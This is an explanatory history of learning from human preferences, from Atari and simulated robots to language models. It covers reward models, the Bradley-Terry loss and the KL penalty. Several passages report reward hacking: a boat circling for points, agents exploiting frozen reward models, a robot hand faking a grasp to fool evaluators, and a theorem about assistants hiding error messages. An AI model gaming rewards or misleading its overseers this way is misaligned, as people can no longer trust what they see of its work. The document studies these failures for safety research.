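# From Atari and simulated robots to ChatGPT: how learning from human preferences was adapted to language models, and how users' feedback entered training

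## Rewards, policies and language models: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later built ChatGPT, and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published an influential version for video games and simulated robots. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI adapted the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

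### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, for example when a game is over. The policy is the rule that picks each action based on the observations and actions so far. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

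In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to play it and six other Atari games from the screen, without telling them the rules (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). The observation was the picture, 210 by 160 pixels, which they shrank to a grey square and stacked four frames deep because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The action was a joystick move, from a set of between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The reward was the change in the score, and an episode was one game.

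The hard part is delay. A point may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so it won't do to favour whatever the agent did just before the point. The standard remedy is to judge an action at time t by the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow, with distant ones marked down:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. The network of Mnih and colleagues estimated, for each possible action, the return that would follow if the agent took that action and played as well as possible afterwards. Training replayed stored moves and adjusted each estimate towards the reward that had followed plus γ times the network's highest estimate for the next screen. The agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally took a random one so that it kept trying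 alternatives. The 2017 system and its language-model successors use policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

The same design worked for all seven games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

A video game comes with a score. A robot does not, and somebody has to write one. Hopper is a one-legged figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its observation is a list of numbers such as height and joint speeds, and its action is three numbers, one torque for each joint. The rewards for such figures are usually short formulas: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used eight simulated robot tasks whose built-in rewards were simple functions of distances, positions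 and velocities. When OpenAI's researchers wanted Hopper to do a backflip, they spent two hours on a formula of their own, which they printed in a footnote to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In words, it comes to this:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

Hopper did flip, though less elegantly than a version trained on people's judgements. No term in the formula concerns the landing.

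### When the score is the wrong target

Anyone who writes a reward is guessing which measurable quantity will match the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a guess that failed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it did not need to finish the race to score on average 20 percent higher than human players.

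The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and a stronger one would only have made the agent circle more efficiently. DeepMind (2020) later classed the points for targets as a shaping reward, given for steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. It observed that such rewards can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they did. The OpenAI post suggested, among other remedies, that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been enough to stop the circling.

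*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had made the general case six months earlier. Its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about what they called accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intends and that arises from poor design. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because thorough cleaning uses bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. This is called reward hacking, because the robot meets the formal conditions for its reward without doing the cleaning that the reward was meant to encourage.

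Amodei and colleagues argued that even competent designers can choose rewards that fail, because the failures have general causes. For example, a robot's sensors show it only part of the room. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions also tends to stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

This was a concern in 2016 because reinforcement learning was improving quickly, its agents and environments were growing more complex, and people were giving machines more direct control. A faulty controller in an industrial process is harder to ignore than a bad recommendation. The evidence was thin. The cleaning robot was fictional, and the paper acknowledged that in the simple systems of the day such faults might not arise, or that engineers could correct them without much harm. The paper was a forecast about stronger systems,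 and it listed experiments that could start at once.

One problem on that list leads directly to the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. Some goals take too long to check often, such as whether a user would be happy with the cleaning after inspecting it for a few hours. The paper called this the problem of scalable oversight. It proposed showing an agent its true reward only occasionally and using a learned model to estimate the reward the rest of the time. An Atari agent might learn to play from a few answers to questions about how many points it had just earned. The paper also warned that an agent could hack the learned reward function if it gave absurdly high values to some odd behaviour.

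Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later worked on the 2017 system at OpenAI, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. OpenAI gave safety as the motive, arguing that people should stop writing goal functions by hand because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour. The 2017 paper uses the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Either task would need a reward computed from the robot's sensors, and it is far from clear what the formula would be.

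### Learning from people before 2017

Instead of writing a formula for the reward, people can demonstrate the task, and the agent can either imitate them or infer a reward from the demonstration. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. A person can also give the rewards directly, but this takes a lot of time. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames for each game, which at 60 frames a second is at least 46 hours of play for someone to watch and rate.

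Researchers had been training agents on people's reactions for years. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER. A person watched the agent and pressed one key for good and another for bad. TAMER used the key presses to fit a model that predicted how much approval each action would earn in a given situation, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. TAMER did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already takes long-term effects into account. People react late, so in fast tasks TAMER spread the credit for each press over the moves made between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it.

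In Knox and Stone's experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. After some practice, a Tetris training session took about 15 minutes, and by the third game the agents were clearing 66 lines on average. No earlier method had learned so fast, though the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. TAMER's speed depended on the problems being small. Its model was a weighted sum of features chosen by the researchers, and Mountain Car has only two quantities, position and speed. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues noted that the method had until then worked only in settings with few dimensions. They applied it to an Atari bowling game, using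 the game's pixels as input, three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used rankings instead of TAMER's key presses, and tested the idea on one robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. In the next version, *APRIL* (2012), the agent demonstrates a complete run, an expert marks it as better or worse than the best run so far, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before choosing what to demonstrate next. After about 15 rankings, it matched a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration. The approach looked promising because it needed so little information, but the tasks were Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy chose a drug dose based on tumour size and toxicity. The preferences also came from a program rather than an expert. For example,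 the program favoured the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked the expert to compare pairs of short clips rather than whole runs, reasoning that people would find clips easier to judge. Both clips in a pair started from the same situation. They tested the method on four standard tasks: Mountain Car, a swinging two-link robot, a pole balanced on a cart and a bicycle. Again the expert was a program. The program chose whichever clip looked more like the behaviour of a good policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

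Christiano and colleagues credited both groups as the closest forerunners of their own method, but noted limits in their work. Akrour's group, they wrote, had used tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. (*APRIL* did use a weighted sum, but a clustering algorithm derived the features from sensor data.) Wilson's group had never tested its method with real human answers. In other work, such as Patrick Pilarski's on training a prosthesis controller, the agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer gave feedback. Atari games need thousands of hours of experience, by Christiano and colleagues' estimate, so it was impractical for a trainer to supervise all of it.

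### Language models and what users ask for

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) said they turned to text because games and simulated robots leave out most of what people care about, while people often express complex information about values in language.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of making such a model, in which it practises this prediction on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web. For a passage of tokens x_1 to x_n, training lowers the quantity

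− Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Whether the text is true, polite or useful to anybody does not enter into the formula.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company sold developers access to, was a model of this kind. According to Fortune (2022), a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more requests: explain climate change to a six-year-old, explain the big bang to a six-year-old. On a web page, a line like the user's could easily belong to a list of similar lines, so this was a sensible prediction, but it was useless as an answer. Jan Leike, by then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely doing the task a user wants. Still, GPT-3 was often able to do the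 task. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), users could "coax" it into a task by wording the prompt carefully, and putting a few worked examples before the request helped.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues called the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason. By alignment they meant training a model to act as the user intends, an idea for which they cited *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and others. The user's intention includes both the explicit instruction and the implicit expectation that the model stay truthful and avoid bias, toxicity and other harm.

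This is a narrower notion than the one in the 2017 paper, which raised concerns about a gap between "our values" and the objectives of AI systems and expressed the hope that such systems would serve "complex human values". Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers (the people OpenAI paid to write and rank answers) and the researchers themselves, rather than to anything so broad. The definition refers to the user's intention, but the training data record what a labeler preferred. These can differ, and the difference matters more when there are millions of users.

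### Dates

- **June 2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind publish their method for learning a reward from comparisons of video clips.
- **September 2019:** Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply reward learning to a pretrained language model.
- **September 2020:** OpenAI researchers publish a larger study, devoted to summarising text.
- **January 2022:** OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default model for its paying developers.
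- **November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI updates GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a reward that includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

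## Learning a reward from pairs of video clips

The 2017 system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action (in the Atari games, only the last four frames) and returns a number. The agent never receives the game's own score, so this number is its only reward.

### Three processes at once

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes three processes that run in parallel:

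1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of that play, and a person compares them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the person's answers so far.

The policy's recordings go to the person, the person's answers go to the reward model, and the reward model's new weights go back to the policy's training. These processes run without waiting for one another, so the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards, and used A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots.

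The person can choose left, right, tie or "can't tell". The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards every "can't tell". Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds per pair. For the Atari tasks, they first played the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw in it and ignoring how the agent had got there. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker.

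An agent can pick up the goal of a task from other cues, so the researchers removed the ones they noticed. They blacked out the score in the games and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. They also stopped the simulator from ending an episode when a robot fell over, because an agent could have learned from this alone that falling was bad.

### From a choice to a number

A person supplies a choice between two clips, but the policy needs a number at every step. To get from one to the other, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Add up the reward model's outputs over the steps of each clip, and call the sums S₁ and S₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

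P = e^{S₁} / (e^{S₁} + e^{S₂})

Only the difference between the sums matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the outputs add up to 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.0 for clip 2. Then P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. The researchers adjusted this figure because people sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The system therefore assumes that 10 percent of answers are random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which reused the design, gives the corrected probability as 0.9P + 0.05. In this example, that is about 71 percent.

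Training then compares the predictions with the answers. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all recorded comparisons:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P + μ₂ log (1 − P) ]

Here P is the corrected probability. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5.

In the example, the comparison adds −log 0.708, or 0.35, to the loss if the person picks clip 1, and −log 0.292, or 1.23, if the person picks clip 2. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights. After a vote for clip 2, this raises the outputs for clip 2 and lowers those for clip 1. If the sums moved to 1.6 for clip 1 and 1.4 for clip 2, the loss on this comparison would fall from 1.23 to 0.79. Because a vote for clip 2 was less expected, it pushes the difference between the sums about 2.4 times as strongly as a vote for clip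 1 would.

The 10 percent allowance limits the effect of a mistaken answer. The corrected probability never drops below 0.05, so one answer can add at most 3.0 to the loss. Without the allowance, a wrong key press on a pair whose sums differ by 10 would add 10, and training would distort the network's other predictions to reduce that loss.

An Atari clip has 25 steps, and a single choice between two clips does not show which steps made one better. The network can learn this only from many comparisons in which similar moments recur. The choices also do not determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same amount to the reward at every step raises both clips' sums equally and changes no prediction. The researchers therefore rescaled the outputs to an average of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the policy.

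A network can easily memorise a few hundred or a few thousand answers, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs people would compare. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winners, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most, to avoid asking about pairs that the models already agreed on. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks random pairs worked better. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over random pairs and dropped both the selection method and the ensemble.

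The Bradley-Terry formula has stayed in use longer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in November 2026, calls reward models based on it the most common type. For language models, the formula uses one score for the whole answer instead of a sum of rewards over steps.

People may not judge clips by summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, so the formula favours the one that is about to crash, but they suspect most readers would choose the other. They propose scoring a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In a grid-world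 task, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

Judging by regret requires a person to recognise the best play, which is hard for someone who has played for only five minutes. According to *SP3O* (2026), most later work, including InstructGPT, has kept the summed-reward assumption. The alternative proposed in *SP3O* is easier for people than judging by regret, since they only have to guess how the policy they are watching would continue. The 2017 instructions probably reduced the problem by telling contractors to judge only the clip, though a person who sees a car heading for a wall may find it hard to ignore what would happen next.

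### What a few hours of answers could teach

To measure success, the researchers mostly used tasks that have a true reward and hid it from the agent. They compared agents trained on people's answers with agents trained directly on the true reward. They also trained agents on synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On the eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. People's answers were typically a little less useful than synthetic ones, and at worst about half as efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better, apparently because the contractors' instructions put standing upright first. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is easier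 to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high score. The conference version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adds two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the use of a bonus for random exploration.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or nearly matched agents trained on the score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic answers improved a good deal but never caught up with those trained on the score. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer synthetic ones. The researchers attributed this difference to mistakes, disagreements between contractors labeling the same run, and contractors working at uneven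 rates, which concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation.

In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because a clip of under two seconds is hard to follow. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the project (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was blunter than the paper and said the system "failed to work at all" in games like Q*bert and Breakout.

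In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on people's choices beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the true score. The score goes up when the player overtakes cars, which an agent making random moves hardly ever does, so it has little to learn from. People tended to favour clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because the people were making up for a weakness in how the algorithm explored. DQN, the algorithm from DeepMind's earlier Atari work, did about as well from the score alone. When Ibarz and colleagues later combined DQN with synthetic answers, the agent scored about 1,600 points, while the 2017 algorithm had scored about zero from synthetic answers.

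Each result with human labels also comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the authors did the labelling. Small differences between the results with human labels and those with synthetic labels therefore mean little.

The method was meant mainly for teaching behaviour for which no reward exists, and in these tests the authors made all the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. OpenAI reported that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep its car level with other cars instead of passing them, although it made mistakes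 when the background changed. These tests have no score, so the evidence is a set of videos.

The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game covered 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million that the agent took. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing cost about $25. Since computing already cost almost as much as the labour, they concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of answers further. Alongside *Gathering human feedback*, OpenAI released an open-source version of the system, which included a web app for comparing clips. One of the algorithms in the release was PPO, which OpenAI later used on language models.

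### The answers have to keep pace with the policy

The researchers also tested the system by removing or replacing one component at a time. In one test, they collected all the answers at the start of training, using clips from an untrained policy. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

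The reward model had learned from the policy's early, unskilled play, and the policy then reached situations that nobody had judged. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong, apparently that the player should not miss the ball. Leike and colleagues explained that a reward model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which draws the agent towards them. By then nobody was comparing clips, although a person who saw one of those rallies next to a winning shot would have chosen the winning shot.

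The full system avoids this by collecting comparisons throughout training. On Atari, 500 comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the rest arrived at a gradually falling rate. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000. OpenAI later also tried collecting human judgments in large batches for text, where continuous collection is more awkward.

The researchers also tested different forms of the question. When they replaced the clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance dropped sharply. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, though less per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was going on. In another test, the reward model learned from each clip's exact total reward instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither method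 was consistently better on Atari. A program supplied the exact totals. People would have been less reliable, since the researchers had found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from them than consistent scores.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a harsher version of the Pong test. They froze reward models from successful runs, trained on thousands of answers about increasingly good play, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than the original ones. Their predicted reward climbed while their game score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the frozen model. When annotators kept answering during training, the researchers saw only temporary dips of this kind, since an annotator could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it often.

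So a reward model that has trained one good agent may still be a poor description of the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem with Half-Cheetah. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the agent trained between rounds of questions. With more training, that agent performed better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model performed worse. They attribute this to the clips coming to show mostly skilled movement, so that the reward model gave little useful guidance to an untrained agent.

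In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues found that using an ensemble of five reward models removed the failures, because averaging lowered the falsely high rewards that single networks gave to places the first agent had rarely visited. All of their answers were synthetic and their tasks were simple, so it is unclear how well the ensemble would work with human answers or harder tasks. They argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method should be considered a way of learning a policy, with the reward as an aid.

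### Starting from demonstrations

Steady feedback doesn't help if the clips are all alike. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random almost never scores, so most pairs give a person no reason to prefer either clip. Ibarz and colleagues also pointed out that preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

The researchers addressed both problems by adding demonstrations from an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes for each game. The policy first learned to imitate the tester. An annotator, usually a program rather than a person, then compared clips of the policy's play, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. Training continued as in the 2017 work, up to a total of 6,800 comparisons. In some runs the researchers also generated comparisons without an annotator, by pairing clips of the policy's early play with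 clips of the tester's and marking the tester's as better.

Combining demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro the agent outscored the tester. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They mattered most in games where exploring is hard, such as Montezuma's Revenge. There, preferences alone produced no progress, while the combination with free answers reached about 3,000 points, compared with the tester's average of 33,000.

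The demonstrations also passed on the tester's limits to the agent. In Breakout, a strong player tunnels through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind it. The tester never did this, and the answers generated automatically from the demonstrations made the agent worse.

### When the answers themselves mislead

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of these runs with contractors in place of the program. The results were better in one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers, but these mistakes did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

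The larger problem was that they tried to coach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, and the agent learned to drop the ball sometimes to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive. The same habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro in 2017. It works when the intermediate step leads to the goal and the agent can't earn the reward for it in some other way, but a contractor can't easily judge this from clips of under two seconds.

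People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's June 2017 post shows a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth well from the flat image. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge distance, which solved the problem in this case.

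More labels would have fixed the Pong rallies, because a person could see what was wrong with them, but more labels from the same camera would have strengthened the error with the hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this problem. It assumes that people choose the clip they believe has the higher return, given what they can see. If a given situation always looks the same to the person, even unlimited comparisons can lead to a policy that falls short of the true optimum. Any such policy must make its results look better than they are, give up some return to make a good impression, or both. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so a user who sees a clean log prefers it to an assistant that shows the errors.

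They also studied a mathematical remedy that builds the person's limited view into the reward model. This requires knowing what people believe about the parts they cannot see, and even then their answers sometimes do not determine the true reward. OpenAI's white lines were a simpler remedy that gave the evaluators a better view.

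## Replacing the game with text

The white lines made one simulated scene easier for people to judge. OpenAI's researchers also hoped for a more general remedy, in which an AI system would tell people things that help them judge it. Such a system has to use language, and Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for moving to text in 2019. They had in mind proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI systems.

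Language can also express distinctions that a game like Pong can't, such as whether a statement is a lie. OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* gives "don't lie" as its example of a criterion that reward learning on text can bring into training. Training for dialogue is even harder, because it is difficult to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it.

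There was also a practical reason to try human preferences on text. Researchers already used reinforcement learning on text, but mostly with rewards calculated by a formula. For summaries, this was usually ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases from a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and found correlations of only about 0.3. They then trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train summarisers. In a small test with 20 articles and three judges, the summariser trained with the new reward produced the better-rated summary for 75 percent of the articles and the one trained with ROUGE did so for 15 percent, even though the new summaries had lower ROUGE scores. Ziegler and colleagues were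 working on the same idea at the time, with a larger language model and many more labels.

### The parts and their replacements

A language model fits the reinforcement learning framework fairly easily. The model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,257. The environment does little more than add that token to the text. The table compares the system from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* with its successor.

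| Part | Games and robots, 2017 | Text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | An Atari game or a physics simulator | A prompt: a book excerpt, a news article or a Reddit post |
| Action | A joystick move or a set of joint torques | The next token |
| What people judge | A clip of one to two seconds | A continuation of up to 24 tokens, or a summary of up to 75 |
| Options per question | Two | Four |
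| Policy at the start | An untrained network | GPT-2, with 774 million parameters |
| Reward model | A small network trained from scratch | A copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer |
| Reward | A number at every step | One number for the whole text |
| Learning algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO |

The largest change is where training starts. In 2017 the policy and the reward model both began with random weights, and the reward model for the robots had just two layers of 64 units. Ziegler and colleagues started both networks from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. For the book excerpts, they first trained it further on books. The policy could already write sentences and the reward model could build on what GPT-2 had learned about language, so people's answers only had to steer existing abilities.

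The researchers tried to use a single network as both the reward model and the policy, but failed. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million practice texts for the policy, and they could not get the shared network to do both tasks well without overfitting to the labels.

Labelers chose among four texts because reading the prompt takes time, and a labeler who has read it once can judge four texts almost as easily as two. In an earlier version, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, their scores drifted as the policy changed, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a simple guessing strategy could pass the quality checks.

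With four options, the Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally. If y₀ to y₃ are the texts and the labeler picks y_b, the loss is

loss = − average of log [ e^{r(x, y_b)} / Σᵢ e^{r(x, yᵢ)} ]

where x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Suppose the four scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The predicted chance that the labeler picks the top-scoring text is 46 percent, and if that happens the loss is 0.79. If the labeler picks the lowest-scoring text, which had a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.29. Ziegler and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. Minimising it in that form would teach the reward model to give the chosen text the lowest score.

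PPO, a policy gradient method like the algorithms used in 2017, then trains the policy. The policy generates a batch of texts (1,024 for the style tasks), the reward model scores them, and PPO goes over the batch four times. To keep the steps small, PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20 percent from what it was when the policy generated the batch.

One part of the reward was still written by hand. Labelers found complete sentences easier to judge, so a continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens got a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's score.

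### A charge for leaving GPT-2 behind

PPO limits how much the policy changes at each step, but not how far it moves in total. Training on two million texts takes about 2,000 batches, enough for the policy to end up almost anywhere. To show this, the researchers replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and used PPO to maximise its score alone. For prompts from quite different stories, the policy produced the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's score for this string was a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

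The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy answers prompt x with text y, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the original model does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

KL(π, ρ) = average of log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], over texts y that the policy writes

The researchers wanted a policy with a high average score and a small divergence, so the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) minus β times KL(π, ρ), where β sets the price of drifting. Both terms are averages over the same texts. They can therefore go into a single reward for each text:

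R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the policy writes two summaries of one article. The first scores 2.0, but the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as GPT-2 to write it, a log-ratio of 8. The second scores 1.5, but the policy is only about 7 times as likely as GPT-2 to write it, a log-ratio of 2.

- First summary: 2.0 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.2
- Second summary: 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.3

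The second summary wins despite its lower score. If β were 0.03, the first would win by 1.76 to 1.44. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. OpenAI's code uses this to deduct each token's share of the penalty as it comes and adds the reward model's score only at the last token, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains. (The numerical example there adds the penalty. Subtraction is correct, since adding it would pay the policy to drift.)

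Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes. It keeps the output varied, because a policy that always writes the same text has a large log-ratio on that text. It also keeps the policy near the kind of writing that people have judged, where the reward model's scores are still valid. Finally, in the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, the policy still wrote gibberish, though it was slightly more varied.

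For a fixed reward model, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^{r(x, y)/β} over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, substitute it into the average reward, which becomes

average R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the average is highest when π equals π*.

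The best policy is the original model with its probabilities reweighted by score. With β at 0.1, scoring 0.5 higher than another text multiplies a text's odds relative to that other text by e⁵, or about 148. If GPT-2 is a thousand times less likely to write the higher-scoring text, the best policy will still write the other one more often. A very large β leaves GPT-2 almost unchanged, and as β shrinks towards zero the policy concentrates its probability on the top-scoring text, however strange.

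Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible text, so the formula doesn't replace training. It can still be used to judge how well training worked. In the test with the review classifier, the researchers estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After 2 million texts, PPO was still well below that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

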